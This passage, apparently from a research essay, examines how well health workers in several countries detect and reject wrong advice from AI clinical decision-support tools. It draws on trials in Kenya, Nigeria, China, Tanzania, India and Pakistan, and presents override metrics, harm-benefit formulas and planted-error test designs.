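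The physicians who graded the records provide a partial check on the colours. They found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment signal ended red, 54% where it ended yellow and 34% where it ended green, so the colours were informative about treatment. But in about a third of the visits that stayed red, the physicians saw no treatment error, so the clinician may have been right to leave the plan alone. A third of the visits that ended green contained an error that the tool had not flagged or had stopped flagging. The colours for tests were not informative, as the physicians found errors in 29% of red visits, 33% of yellow and 31% of green.

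### The same override rate from good and bad overseers

Suppose a tool gives three workers the same 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Each worker overrides 20 of the 100.

| | Right advice overridden (of 80) | Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | Override rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker who catches every error | 0 | 20 | 20% | 100 points |
| Worker who overrides at random | 16 | 4 | 20% | 0 points |
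| Worker who overrides only good advice | 20 | 0 | 20% | −25 points |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell these workers apart. The second worker does not improve the tool's advice by filtering it, and the third makes it worse. The Kano workers were much closer to the second than to the first, since they followed advice that agreed with the physician only slightly more often than advice that did not.

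The rate becomes more useful once somebody has estimated how often the tool is wrong. If workers override more advice than is wrong, some of what they reject must be good:

*good advice lost ≥ override rate − share of advice that is wrong*

If workers override 40% of a tool's advice and 10% of the advice is wrong, they override correct advice in at least 30 of every 100 cases. If they instead override 5% of the advice and 20% of it is wrong, they follow wrong advice in at least 15 of every 100 cases.

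After the first month, Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally of high quality, and concluded that clinicians were too often ignoring good advice. They needed the review as well as the count, because the same left-in-red rate would have been a good sign if most of the alerts had been false.

### Why clinicians in rural China passed over the advice

A count of overrides also leaves out the reasons for them, which are easier to learn by watching people work. In the summer of 2019, researchers spent ten days in six rural clinics in Pinggu, on the edge of Beijing, and interviewed 22 clinicians about Brilliant Doctor, a tool the clinics had had for about six months. *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that sat beside the patient record and listed likely diagnoses, each with a confidence score, along with tests and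 drugs. The system is old now, but many of the obstacles to using it had little to do with the quality of its medical advice.

Lack of time was the most obvious reason for not using the tool. A doctor in these clinics might see 75 patients in a day and spend two to four minutes on each, often with other patients waiting in the same room. Getting the fullest advice meant clicking through about 50 screening questions, which took at least ten minutes. Clinicians also told the researchers that about 80% of their patients had come for a repeat prescription or hospital referral. For these patients, they opened a saved template instead of consulting the tool.

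When clinicians did look at the advice, they often could not carry it out. The program suggested CT scans to clinics that had no scanner and drugs that their pharmacies did not stock. It had no link to the pharmacy, so clinicians kept handwritten lists of what was available that week. It also did not take account of a patient's income or insurance. Under a strict definition, a log should record an override when a doctor declines to order a scan that nobody nearby can perform, but this would not show whether the doctor can recognise bad advice.

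Other reasons had more to do with the advice itself. Clinicians distrusted suggestions with a confidence score of around 30%, and complained that the program did not explain its drug warnings. Surgeons and practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine found that the program hardly covered their work. Some clinicians disliked having software set the order of their questions. There were also practical problems. The program's window took up a third of the screen and could cover the "Save" button, and most of the clinicians had received very little training.

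An override log would not record some uses of the tool. Many clinicians compared its suggestions with a diagnosis they had already made, and one said that a match made him more confident. If the tool and the clinician were both wrong, the match would have made the mistake harder to catch. In another case, the program advised one pill a day of tamsulosin, a drug for prostate problems, and the clinician followed the advice. Some of his older patients took two without asking him and told him that it worked well, so he read the drug's description at the pharmacy and found that it allowed one or two. A log would have recorded that he followed the advice, but he learned that it was incomplete because of his patients.

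The study's participants were mostly physicians and surgeons, with 6 to 32 years of practice. They had more training than many village doctors, who might be less willing to disagree with a program or have even less time to read its advice.

More recent figures from China show how widely such tools have spread but contain little information about how people respond to them. By one count reported in The Wire China, more than 755 hospitals and clinics had deployed DeepSeek's model by May 2025. In Midu, a mountainous county in Yunnan province, a system that began in December 2024 covers three county hospitals, eight township health centres and 89 village clinics. According to a blog post by jeffxiong, *AI Cures a Poor County*, it had logged more than 900,000 calls by April 2026, over 300,000 of them to the diagnostic module for the lower-level clinics. Those 300,000 average about six a day for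 each township centre and village clinic.

A call shows that the software ran, perhaps automatically, but not that a doctor read the answer. The post also says that misdiagnoses in Midu fell by 20% in a year, but it doesn't say who judged the diagnoses. Without knowing how often Midu's village doctors disagreed with the system, we can't tell whether they were overseeing it or simply using it.

### Malaria tests and rule-based protocols

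A malaria rapid test is about the simplest aid a health worker can have. It needs a drop of blood and shows a line if the patient is infected. The standard advice is to give a malaria drug if the result is positive and to look for another cause of the fever if it is negative. A worker who gives the drug after a negative result has overridden the test.

A register can show that a worker followed a test when she actually misread it. For example, she might read a negative test as positive, record it as positive and treat the patient. *Assessing the accuracy of the recording and reporting of malaria rapid diagnostic test results in four African countries* describes a way to distinguish misreading a result from ignoring it. In 2023, research assistants in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Uganda spent four to six months photographing the tests that health facilities performed. They also noted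 who had done each test, the result in the register, the diagnosis and the treatment. A trained panel read the photographs.

With these details, researchers can tell whether a worker who treated an uninfected patient misread the test or read it correctly and ignored the result. Better training in reading tests might help in the first case but would do little in the second. The assistants in three of the countries photographed the stored tests again after a week and after a month to learn whether the result stays readable long enough for a later check.

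The Kano plans give some idea of how often workers intend to ignore a malaria test. Most workers wrote that they would give a malaria drug only if the test was positive. Malaria treatment was wrong in 3% of the unaided plans, a figure that includes wrong doses and missed treatment as well as drugs for people who tested negative. Abaluck and colleagues warn that their study may understate unnecessary treatment. The workers knew that researchers were watching, no patient was pressing them for a drug, and they would earn nothing by prescribing one. The clinics also had rules against overusing malaria drugs. Some or all of these restraints may be missing in an ordinary clinic or drug shop.

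A worker who accepts a negative malaria test result may also give the patient an unnecessary antibiotic. A log that tracked only malaria drugs would record good compliance and omit the antibiotic error.

Rule-based protocols on phones and tablets have more steps, so there are more places to depart from the advice. ALMANACH and ePOCT+, for example, lead a health worker through the examination of a sick child to a recommended treatment. *Lessons from the field* (Mishra, Wynberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the introduction of an app for fever in rural Cambodia. A worker can leave such an app closed, skip a measurement and enter a likely value, or reach the final recommendation and give a different treatment. Software can easily record a different treatment if she enters what she gave, but it can't detect an invented breathing rate.

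Making a step compulsory does not solve this problem. When Brilliant Doctor required answers to questions that clinicians considered pointless, they ticked "Not applicable" to reach the next page, so the form was complete even though they had not asked the patient. Staehelin and colleagues want tools to require the steps that matter most for safety, but the log will show no overrides at those steps, whatever the worker did.

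Penda's experience suggests that clinicians will follow simple rules when their organisation supports them in doing so. In 2019 and 2020, before it used language models, Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its patient records. Korom and colleagues report that within a year, adherence to guidelines had risen from the national baseline of 40% to more than 90%. Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so the rise can't all be attributed to the decision trees. The adherence figure also includes clinicians who knew the guideline and would have followed it without a prompt.

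Shortages can prevent a worker from following advice she accepts. *Drug shortages limit village health teams' ability to treat children* (Musenze, 2026) reports on a Makerere University study of teams that provide basic care in central Uganda. Their training had improved, but a lack of medicines was keeping them from treating children, and only about a third of them had first-aid supplies. If an app told such a worker to give a drug she did not have, the log would not show whether she lacked the drug or disagreed with the advice. A short list of reasons to tick, such as "out of stock", "patient refused" and "I disagree", would separate these cases. The Kano workers' reluctance to report errors suggests that choosing a reason should take no more than one tap.

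### Agreement between a tool and village health teams

Some projects report how often the tool and the worker reach the same conclusion. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a pilot in four districts where an AI-assisted system for tracking illnesses with fever showed high agreement with the judgements of village health teams. That is encouraging if the teams' judgements are good, but the system and the teams can also agree on a wrong answer.

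Suppose 10 of 100 feverish children need to go to hospital. If the tool and the health team both classify every child as safe to stay at home, they agree in all 100 cases and miss all 10 children who need to go. Agreement can also be high by chance. If the tool and the team each select 10% of the children for hospital, at random and independently, they will still agree about 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

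High agreement can also arise because the worker saw the tool's answer first, or because the same guideline shaped both her training and the tool. In either case, her agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right. She could stop an error only by disagreeing with the tool, and a pilot with very high agreement has few disagreements to study.

*Accuracy of recording of malaria rapid diagnostic test results* (2025) used photographs of tests from 16 public health facilities in Uganda, taken as soon as the health worker had finished reading them, and compared the health worker's reading with that of an external panel. This still measures agreement, but the panel judged the same test independently of the health worker. A fever-tracking system could use a similar check if clinicians re-examined a random sample of patients, including some about whom the tool and the village health team had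 agreed.

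## Measuring whether wrong advice is rejected in live care

To find out whether health workers reject wrong advice, researchers have to judge whether each recommendation was right and check whether the worker followed it. Teams in Nigeria and Kenya have done this with real patients. Researchers can also use their figures to estimate whether a clinic would do better by letting workers decide which advice to follow, having them follow all of it, or switching the tool off.

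### The value of letting the worker choose

The follow rate is *g* for good advice and *b* for bad advice, so discrimination is *g − b*. The numbers of good and bad recommendations are *G* and *B*. The ratio *w* is the harm from carrying out one bad recommendation divided by the benefit from carrying out one good one, so *w* is 2 if the harm is twice the benefit.

Compared with the plan the worker would have made alone, and counted in units of one good recommendation carried out, the policies are worth:

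*follow everything = G − wB*

*let the worker filter = gG − wbB*

*ignore everything = 0*

Filtering beats following everything if the bad advice the worker stops would have done more harm than the good advice she loses would have done good. It beats ignoring everything if the good advice she follows outweighs the bad. Both are true only when *w* lies in this range:

*(1 − g)G ÷ (1 − b)B < w < gG ÷ bB*

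The range is empty unless *g* is greater than *b*. Filtering by a worker who is no more likely to follow good recommendations than bad ones is therefore never the best policy, however harmful mistakes are. Worker B in the earlier example followed 80 of 100 good recommendations and 4 of 20 bad ones. Her filtering is the best policy if following a bad recommendation does between 1.25 and 20 times as much harm as following a good one does good. If the harm and benefit are equal, her filtering has a net benefit of 76, compared with 80 for following every recommendation.

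### What the Kano workers followed

Abaluck and colleagues used the physician's plan as their standard and had GPT-5 label the recommendations. In the table, a change towards the physician's plan counts as good and a change away from it counts as bad. The table shows the number of recommendations per 100 patients, with the share that workers followed in brackets. Both value columns assume that *w* is 1, and ignoring every recommendation is always worth zero.

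| Type of recommendation | Good | Bad | Value of following everything | Value of worker's filter | Filter is best if *w* is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 198 (37%) | 132 (34%) | +66 | +30 | 1.4 and 1.7 |
| Prescriptions | 49 (52%) | 43 (35%) | +6 | +10 | 0.8 and 1.7 |
| Laboratory tests | 37 (48%) | 49 (45%) | −12 | −4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
| Instructions for the patient | 36 (34%) | 16 (11%) | +20 | +10 | 1.7 and 6.8 |
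| Symptoms and examination | 73 (24%) | 22 (23%) | +51 | +13 | 3.3 and 3.6 |

Overall, following every recommendation would have been worth more than twice as much as the workers' own choices about which to follow. For prescriptions, the workers' choices gave the best result. For tests, the clinic would have done better to ignore the model, because more than half of the clear recommendations were bad and the workers followed good and bad ones at nearly the same rate.

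Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the workers did not screen out the model's unhelpful suggestions. The overall figures support this, since workers rejected unhelpful suggestions only 4 percentage points more often than helpful ones. They did much better with instructions for the patient, where the gap was 22 points, and with prescriptions, where it was 17. But they also rejected two-thirds of the helpful instructions.

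The overall gap is small partly because the good and bad recommendations differed in type. More than a third of the good recommendations concerned symptoms and examination, which workers seldom acted on whether the advice was good or bad. Most of the bad recommendations concerned drugs and tests, which workers acted on more often. Combining the types therefore lowers the follow rate for good advice and raises it for bad advice. Averaging the gaps within each type, weighted by the number of recommendations, gives a gap of about 10 points instead of 4.

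Chance could easily explain the gap for tests and might explain the overall gap. It is a poor explanation for the gaps in prescriptions and instructions. However, only 21 workers took part, so a few of them could have influenced the result, and the workers followed only about a dozen bad instructions in the whole study.

Another 45 recommendations per 100 patients would have moved the plan neither closer to the physician's nor further from it, for example by replacing one drug the physician had not prescribed with another. Workers followed 19% of these recommendations. If these count as bad advice, overall discrimination rises to 7 points.

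### How far to trust the labels

A direct count of the drugs casts doubt on the result for prescriptions. Per 100 patients, workers followed 25 changes to drugs that GPT-5 labeled good and 15 that it labeled bad, which should have brought their plans closer to the physicians'. But when Abaluck and colleagues compared the drugs in the plans, they found that the revised plans included about five more drugs per 100 patients that the physician had not prescribed, and left out only about one fewer drug that the physician had prescribed.

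Dosage might explain some of this, because GPT-5 could label a corrected dose as a change towards the physician's plan even though the number of matching drugs stayed the same. Workers may also have added drugs that the model had not suggested, or some of the labels may be wrong. Until someone checks the labels by hand, the evidence that the workers filtered drug advice well is weaker than the 17-point gap suggests.

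The two methods give similar results for tests. In a comparison of orders for malaria, urine and anaemia tests that did not use GPT-5's labels, the workers' revised plans differed from the physicians' plans by three or four more tests per 100 patients than the workers' original plans did. This is close to the loss of 4 in the table.

If GPT-5 made its mistakes at random, the workers were better at telling right advice from wrong than the table shows, just as random mistakes by graders make a tool's benefit look smaller. With a fifth of the labels wrong in each group, a true gap of 30 points would appear as 18.

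The physician's plan is also an imperfect standard. A different drug may work as well as the one the physician chose. Because the physicians would have tested only 4 of the 49 patients who had anaemia, a recommendation to test any of the other 45 would usually count as bad advice.

The value of *w* is even harder to settle, because it varies so much between prescriptions that a single value is a crude average. On the scale that the Kano physicians used, a child loses about 370 times as much healthy life from untreated malaria as from an unnecessary antibiotic. So *w* is about 1/370 if the good advice is to treat the malaria and the bad advice is to add the antibiotic, but about 370 if the good advice is to drop the antibiotic and the bad advice is to drop the malaria drug. The full scale is wider still, from eight days of healthy life lost for untreated gout to 28 years for a child in septic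 shock who does not get the right antibiotics.

For tests that cost 50 cents, *w* may well be below 0.7. If it is, the best policy would have been to follow all of the model's test recommendations, assuming that the tests the physician also ordered were useful.

A better method would weigh each recommendation by the healthy time it gains or loses. The physicians did something similar for whole plans, estimating that patients would lose an average of about 1,018 hours of healthy life, or six weeks, under the unaided plans and about 147 hours less under the revised plans. That difference measures the value of letting workers choose which recommendations to follow, compared with ignoring the model. But the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from a gain of five weeks to a loss of three. The physicians did not grade a plan that carried out every recommendation, so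 we don't know how much healthy time following them all would have gained or lost. Future studies could add such a plan with little extra work.

### One thousand red alerts in Kenya

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult avoids some of these problems because doctors judged the advice itself. Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of six Kenyan family physicians, with 10 to 16 years of experience, review 1,000 of the tool's outputs that had produced red alerts. The panel rated 918 at least mostly safe and appropriate, 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 40 neutral.

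Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these visits, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. Agweyu and colleagues also chart what happened to each grade of advice:

| Panel's judgement of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
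| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |

Clinicians fully followed 9 of the 42 unsafe outputs, partly followed 16 and rejected 17. Whether they distinguished safe advice from unsafe advice depends on how partly followed advice is counted. If only full adherence counts, they followed 20% of the safe advice and 21% of the unsafe advice, so they did not distinguish between the two. If partial adherence counts too, they followed 78% of the safe advice and 60% of the unsafe advice, a gap of 18 points.

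When clinicians partly follow unsafe advice, it matters which part they follow. A clinician who accepts a sensible extra test but refuses a dangerous drug from the same alert is doing what an overseer should do. The table would group that clinician with one who prescribed the drug and skipped the test, because both partly followed unsafe advice. With only 16 such cases, a doctor could read them all in an afternoon and report which parts the clinicians kept. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the notes, advice and ratings for 2,000 visits within a year of publication, which may allow others to do this.

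Clinicians fully followed 26% of the advice that the panel considered definitely safe, compared with 12% of the advice it considered mostly safe. But they also rejected the definitely safe advice more often (26% compared with 18%). Perhaps the definitely safe alerts contained a single clear request that clinicians either accepted or refused, while the others contained several suggestions of mixed quality.

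### Over-reliance or under-reliance

Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Clinicians rejected 206 safe alerts outright and followed 25 unsafe ones at least in part. In Kano, workers passed over 124 good recommendations and followed 44 bad ones per 100 patients.

These numbers partly reflect how rare unsafe alerts were, since clinicians had 918 chances to reject safe advice and only 42 to accept unsafe advice. When the advice was unsafe, they followed at least part of it in 25 cases (60%). The 206 rejected alerts matter for how much patients benefit from the tool, but a manager who was counting on clinicians to stop its errors would worry more about those 25 cases.

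Under the formulas, if partly followed advice counts as followed, the clinicians' choices were better than following every alert only if an unsafe alert does more than about 12 times as much harm as a safe one does good. That is possible if the unsafe alerts included dangerous prescriptions and many of the safe ones recommended small improvements. The panel's published grades don't show how much harm or good each alert would have done.

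The panel judged the clinicians' decisions to be justified in only 28.4% of the visits. Most of this result seems to follow from whether the panel considered the advice safe. The panel approved 180 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, and 180 of those 195 involved safe advice. It approved 18 of the 232 decisions not to follow the advice, and 17 of those 232 involved unsafe advice. The matching counts may not cover the same visits, but they suggest that the panel rarely accepted a clinician's reasons for refusing advice that it considered safe.

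Partial adherence accounts for 487 of the 716 decisions that the panel considered unjustified. These could include cases in which a clinician made the most important change and skipped a minor one. The panel also worked from written records, so it may not have known that a patient had refused a test or that the pharmacy had run out of a drug.

### When the tool agrees with a mistake

An earlier study of the same clinics seems to show much worse judgement. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to click a button to ask for advice. Reviewing doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the outputs, 37 of them with major safety concerns. Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 visits and partly adopted it in 42, or 58%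 in total, but they acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

These two rates measure different things, which makes the discrimination they give, −36 points, hard to interpret. Taken at face value, it would mean the clinicians did worse than if they had tossed a coin over each recommendation. Among visits where the clinician's original notes contained a safety problem, the 22% appears to be the share in which the final notes removed or reduced it, so a visit counted as a success only if the clinician changed something. Harmful advice, however, counted as adopted if it appeared in the final notes, even if it was already there before the clinician asked for advice.

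When Agweyu and colleagues audited the 37 outputs with major concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. If the model approved a wrong prescription, the clinician could follow that advice by leaving it unchanged. Many of the concerns were also matters of judgement, and one reviewer had flagged 10 of the 37 outputs.

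Such a case is still a failure of oversight, because neither the clinician nor the tool caught her error, but it doesn't show that the tool caused it. A fairer comparison would count only advice to change a decision, as the Kano study did, and report mistaken approval separately, because combining them makes users look gullible when a tool often agrees with them.

The 2024 study does support the finding that clinicians passed over a lot of good advice. In 420 visits, they kept a risky plan from their original notes, and in 362 of those the tool had given helpful guidance. That is more than five times the 67 visits in which they adopted harmful advice. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

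Some of the tool's mistakes should have been easy to catch. The reviewers found invented or inaccurate content in 50 outputs, often because the model had misread an abbreviation. In one, it took "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. The model also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although such readings are expected in Nairobi, which lies at about 1,800 metres. A clinician can reject both mistakes without knowing more medicine than the model, because she wrote the note and sees such oxygen readings every day.

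### Errors that workers noticed but did not report

The Kano workers reported errors after only 0.5% of visits, although 56% of those who answered at the end said that the model had made some. Clinics therefore probably can't replace much of their reviewing by asking staff to report bad advice.

The contrast is less extreme than it looks, because one figure counts visits and the other counts workers. A typical worker saw about 30 patients, and noticing a single error among them would have been enough for her to agree at the end. Ten workers agreed, so they must have noticed errors in at least ten visits, or 1.6% of the total, but they reported errors in about three. At least seven of the ten therefore either reported none of the errors they noticed or recognised them only later.

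The survey was easier to complete if the worker reported no error, because only a reported error required a written explanation. Researchers could remove this difference by asking for a written comment after a few randomly chosen visits, whether or not the worker reported an error.

Politeness or trust may also have contributed, since 17 of 19 workers said they trusted the model's advice. They could reasonably have trusted it and still believed the model occasionally made mistakes.

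The workers' error reports left out nearly all of the disagreement. Workers didn't follow about 580 bad recommendations during the study, or nearly 200 for every visit in which they reported an error. They probably didn't recognise all of these as bad. They may have ignored some for lack of time, or because the advice was too wordy or too vague, which 44% of the workers complained about.

Penda's safety reports can help a clinic identify serious injuries, but they don't measure how well its clinicians filter the tool's advice. Any member of staff can file a report, and Korom and colleagues found none in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. But staff often file these reports after a patient has been harmed or has narrowly avoided harm. Unsafe advice would usually go unreported if a clinician quietly rejected it or followed it without visible consequences.

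Researchers who compare the advice with the final plan can still miss a mistake in how the advice was carried out. The Kano worker responded to sound advice by deleting a malaria test but keeping the drug, which made her plan less safe. The patient turned out to have malaria, so the drug would have been appropriate anyway. With an uninfected patient, the same mistake would have led to unnecessary treatment and delayed the search for the real cause of the fever. To catch it, a reviewer would have to read the revised plan, not just check whether the worker had responded.

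### Errors without an alert

A worker can't reject advice that the tool never gives. Follow rates and overrides therefore leave out every case in which the tool missed a problem. In Nairobi, Korom and colleagues compared the final colour of AI Consult's signal with the errors that physicians found in the notes:

| Share of visits with an error | Final signal red | Final signal yellow | Final signal green |
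|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours were informative for history, diagnosis and treatment. But the physicians judged only about two-thirds of the treatments with a green signal to be right.

The physicians may have overcounted the errors in green visits, because they often disagreed about the same notes. If they missed a fifth of the real errors and wrongly reported errors in a fifth of the visits without any, as in the earlier example, about 23% of green visits would truly have a treatment error, and nearly all of the diagnostic errors reported in green visits would be false alarms. The table is therefore better evidence that the treatment and diagnosis colours carry information than of exactly how many errors occur in green visits.

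The table also does not show that green signals made clinicians careless, because it includes both clinicians who saw the colours and clinicians for whom the software recorded them secretly. Penda could test for carelessness by comparing the two groups' remaining errors in visits where the model's first check came back green. If clinicians who saw the green signal made more errors, it was probably discouraging them from checking their own work.

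Advice was also missing in the 2024 study, where 37 of the 115 harmful outputs left out a critical diagnosis that the clinician should have considered. Clinicians could have corrected these outputs only by thinking of the diagnosis themselves, which is harder than rejecting a drug named on the screen.

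## Testing detection with deliberately wrong advice

Live care produces too few errors to show how well health workers catch them. Agweyu and colleagues found 42 unsafe alerts per 1,000. At that rate, doctors would have to review about 2,400 alerts to collect 100 unsafe ones, and more if the tool improved. Researchers can write 100 wrong answers much faster. They give health workers written cases with advice attached, some of it deliberately wrong, and record who follows the wrong advice. These planted errors endanger no patient, and the researchers know in advance which advice is wrong.

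Written cases are less realistic than real consultations. A worker who reads a case on a tablet can't see the patient, so she can't catch an error from something the notes leave out, which probably makes her look worse at catching errors than she is. But she also has no queue outside the door and knows that somebody is watching how she answers, which probably makes her look better. Researchers could make the test more realistic by planting errors in consultations with actors playing patients, like those who visited the doctors in Luohe.

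### Designing the test

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an experiment on medical emergencies with a simulated tool that was right 75% of the time. The researchers chose this rate to produce enough errors to study over-reliance, but not so many that participants would distrust the tool.

Even so, the simulated tool was wrong far more often than the Kenyan alerts. A worker who sees an error every few cases may become more watchful than one whose tool has been right for weeks. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite evidence that a tool's early mistakes make people rely on it less later. They also reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how behaviour changes with repeated use. A test with ten cases mostly measures how people respond to a tool that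 is new to them.

Researchers must also decide how plausible the errors should be. An absurd error shows only whether the worker is reading, while a subtle one might fool a specialist. In the emergency experiment, the researchers put the wrong recommendations on borderline cases, where a real tool might be wrong. Errors taken from a real tool's log would be better because they also include omissions, such as the missing diagnoses in the 2024 Nairobi study, which a test made up only of false statements would not cover.

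If the worker answers before she sees the advice, researchers can count how often wrong advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. But answering first may make her harder to mislead. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. The test should therefore present the advice at the same point as the clinic's own tool does.

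Participants learn how far to trust the tool if they get feedback after each case, so researchers should withhold it unless they want to study that learning. After the last case, researchers should explain the tool's errors, because a health worker may otherwise leave believing the wrong advice.

The number of participants depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate *b*, the follow rate for wrong advice, within a given margin, researchers need roughly:

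*judgements of wrong advice = 1.96² × b(1 − b) ÷ margin²*

If *b* is 50% and the margin is 10 percentage points, this comes to 96 judgements. The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but a trusting worker will tend to follow all the wrong advice she sees. Researchers therefore multiply the result by:

*1 + (m − 1) × r*

*m* is the number of wrong answers each worker sees, and *r* measures how alike one worker's judgements are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five wrong answers per worker and an *r* of 0.2, the number of judgements needed rises from 96 to 173, which requires 35 workers. If the same workers also judged five right answers each, the researchers could measure discrimination to within about 14 points. The measurement might be somewhat more precise than that, because a worker's general readiness to agree raises both follow rates and partly cancels out in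 the difference between them.

### Random advice in Tanzanian drug shops

An early experiment in Tanzania shows how much these choices matter. The country has more than 14,000 accredited drug shops, and patients often go to one first. In November 2022, Salim, Allen and colleagues gave eight dispensers ten written cases each (*Understanding how the use of AI decision support tools affect critical thinking*, 2023). For every case, the dispenser chose one of four similar diagnoses, saw what an "AI" had chosen and could then change her answer. The software picked at random from the three diagnoses she had not chosen and gave no reasons.

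The dispensers switched to the software's answer in 20 of the 80 cases (25%), changed to some other answer in 5, and kept their own in 55. One dispenser never switched to the software's answer, and another switched to it in 7 of her 10 cases. Afterwards, the dispensers rated the software's reliability at 4.5 out of 5 on average.

The dispensers had good reasons to defer to the software, so the 25% is not a good measure of blind trust. After each case, the interviewer, who was a doctor, announced a "correct" answer designed to confirm the software's choice. A dispenser who kept her own answer therefore heard from a doctor that she was wrong and the software was right. After a few cases, it made sense to switch every time. Yet the dispensers switched no more often in their last five cases than in their first five, ten times in each. Salim and colleagues suggest that they may have been thinking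 critically, known the later conditions better, or wanted to prove themselves.

Switching also did little to reduce their accuracy. Before seeing the software's choice, the dispensers picked the right diagnosis in 31% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The random software was right in 27.5%. Some switches may have corrected a mistake, but Salim and colleagues do not report how many, so we can't calculate discrimination.

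Eight dispensers are also too few to estimate the switching rate precisely. Because they differed so much from one another, the plausible range for the true rate is roughly 7% to 43%, wider than the 16% to 34% it would be if the 80 answers were independent.

The paper mentions no debriefing. The dispensers knew only that they were testing a new tool, and some may have gone back to their shops believing wrong diagnoses that a doctor had confirmed.

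### Half the answers wrong in Rajasthan

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) provides a better test of detection. In August 2024, the researchers worked with 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan, who had been in the role for 15 years on average and had never used a chatbot built on a language model. Each woman read four mock WhatsApp exchanges and said whether she would follow the chatbot's answer. Half of the answers across the sample were wrong, which the researchers explained at the end of each session.

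Two of each woman's four questions had a clear answer in the official guidance, such as when to give a newborn the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. The other two described contested situations, such as a family that resists a hospital birth.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear questions | 84.7% | 58.7% | 26.0 points |
| Contested questions | 85.5% | 61.7% | 23.8 points |

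Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that ambiguity weakened the ASHAs' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but each follow rate is based on only about 60 answers, so chance could easily explain a two-point difference. It is more worrying that the ASHAs accepted more than half of the wrong answers to the clear questions, which came from their own training curriculum.

Some of the answers scored as correct are debatable. For example, the researchers scored continuing to counsel a family that refuses a hospital birth as right and stopping as wrong, but one ASHA told them that she sometimes can't push because the family becomes aggressive. An ASHA who accepted the "wrong" advice may have had a real family in mind. The averages also combine four versions of the chatbot with different voices, and participants followed wrong advice much more often with some versions than with others.

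Across both kinds of question, the ASHAs followed about 85% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. The Kenyan clinical officers, who had trained for far longer, followed 78% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, counting alerts they partly followed. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but the ASHAs don't look much worse at telling right advice from wrong.

A planted-error test can't measure how often a real tool is wrong, so a clinic has to get that figure elsewhere and combine it with the test results. Suppose ASHAs filtered advice at these rates, and the tool gave 918 safe pieces of advice for every 42 unsafe ones, as in Kenya. By the earlier formula, their filtering would be better than following all the advice only if an unsafe piece did more than about eight times as much harm as a safe piece did good.

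### Physicians trained to use AI

Training in how AI fails might help people catch more of its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the others, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

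Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received the errors. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

These averages appear to cover all six cases, which would dilute the effect of the errors, since only three cases contained them. If both groups did equally well on cases with sound advice, the physicians who received errors named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with a planted error, compared with about 90% for those who received sound advice. They still reached the right diagnosis in most of these cases, though some may never have looked at the bad advice.

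The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. We can't tell whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that comparison. Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time unaided and 50% of the time when they saw inaccurate AI predictions.

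In the Pakistani trial, all the physicians also took the 20-hour course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The course may have helped, but it clearly did not fully protect the physicians from being misled by wrong advice.

Wrong advice can mislead nurses too. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how urgently patients needed care. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%, and the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. These percentages refer to a score based on ratings of concern from 0 to 10, so they don't measure how often participants followed the advice.

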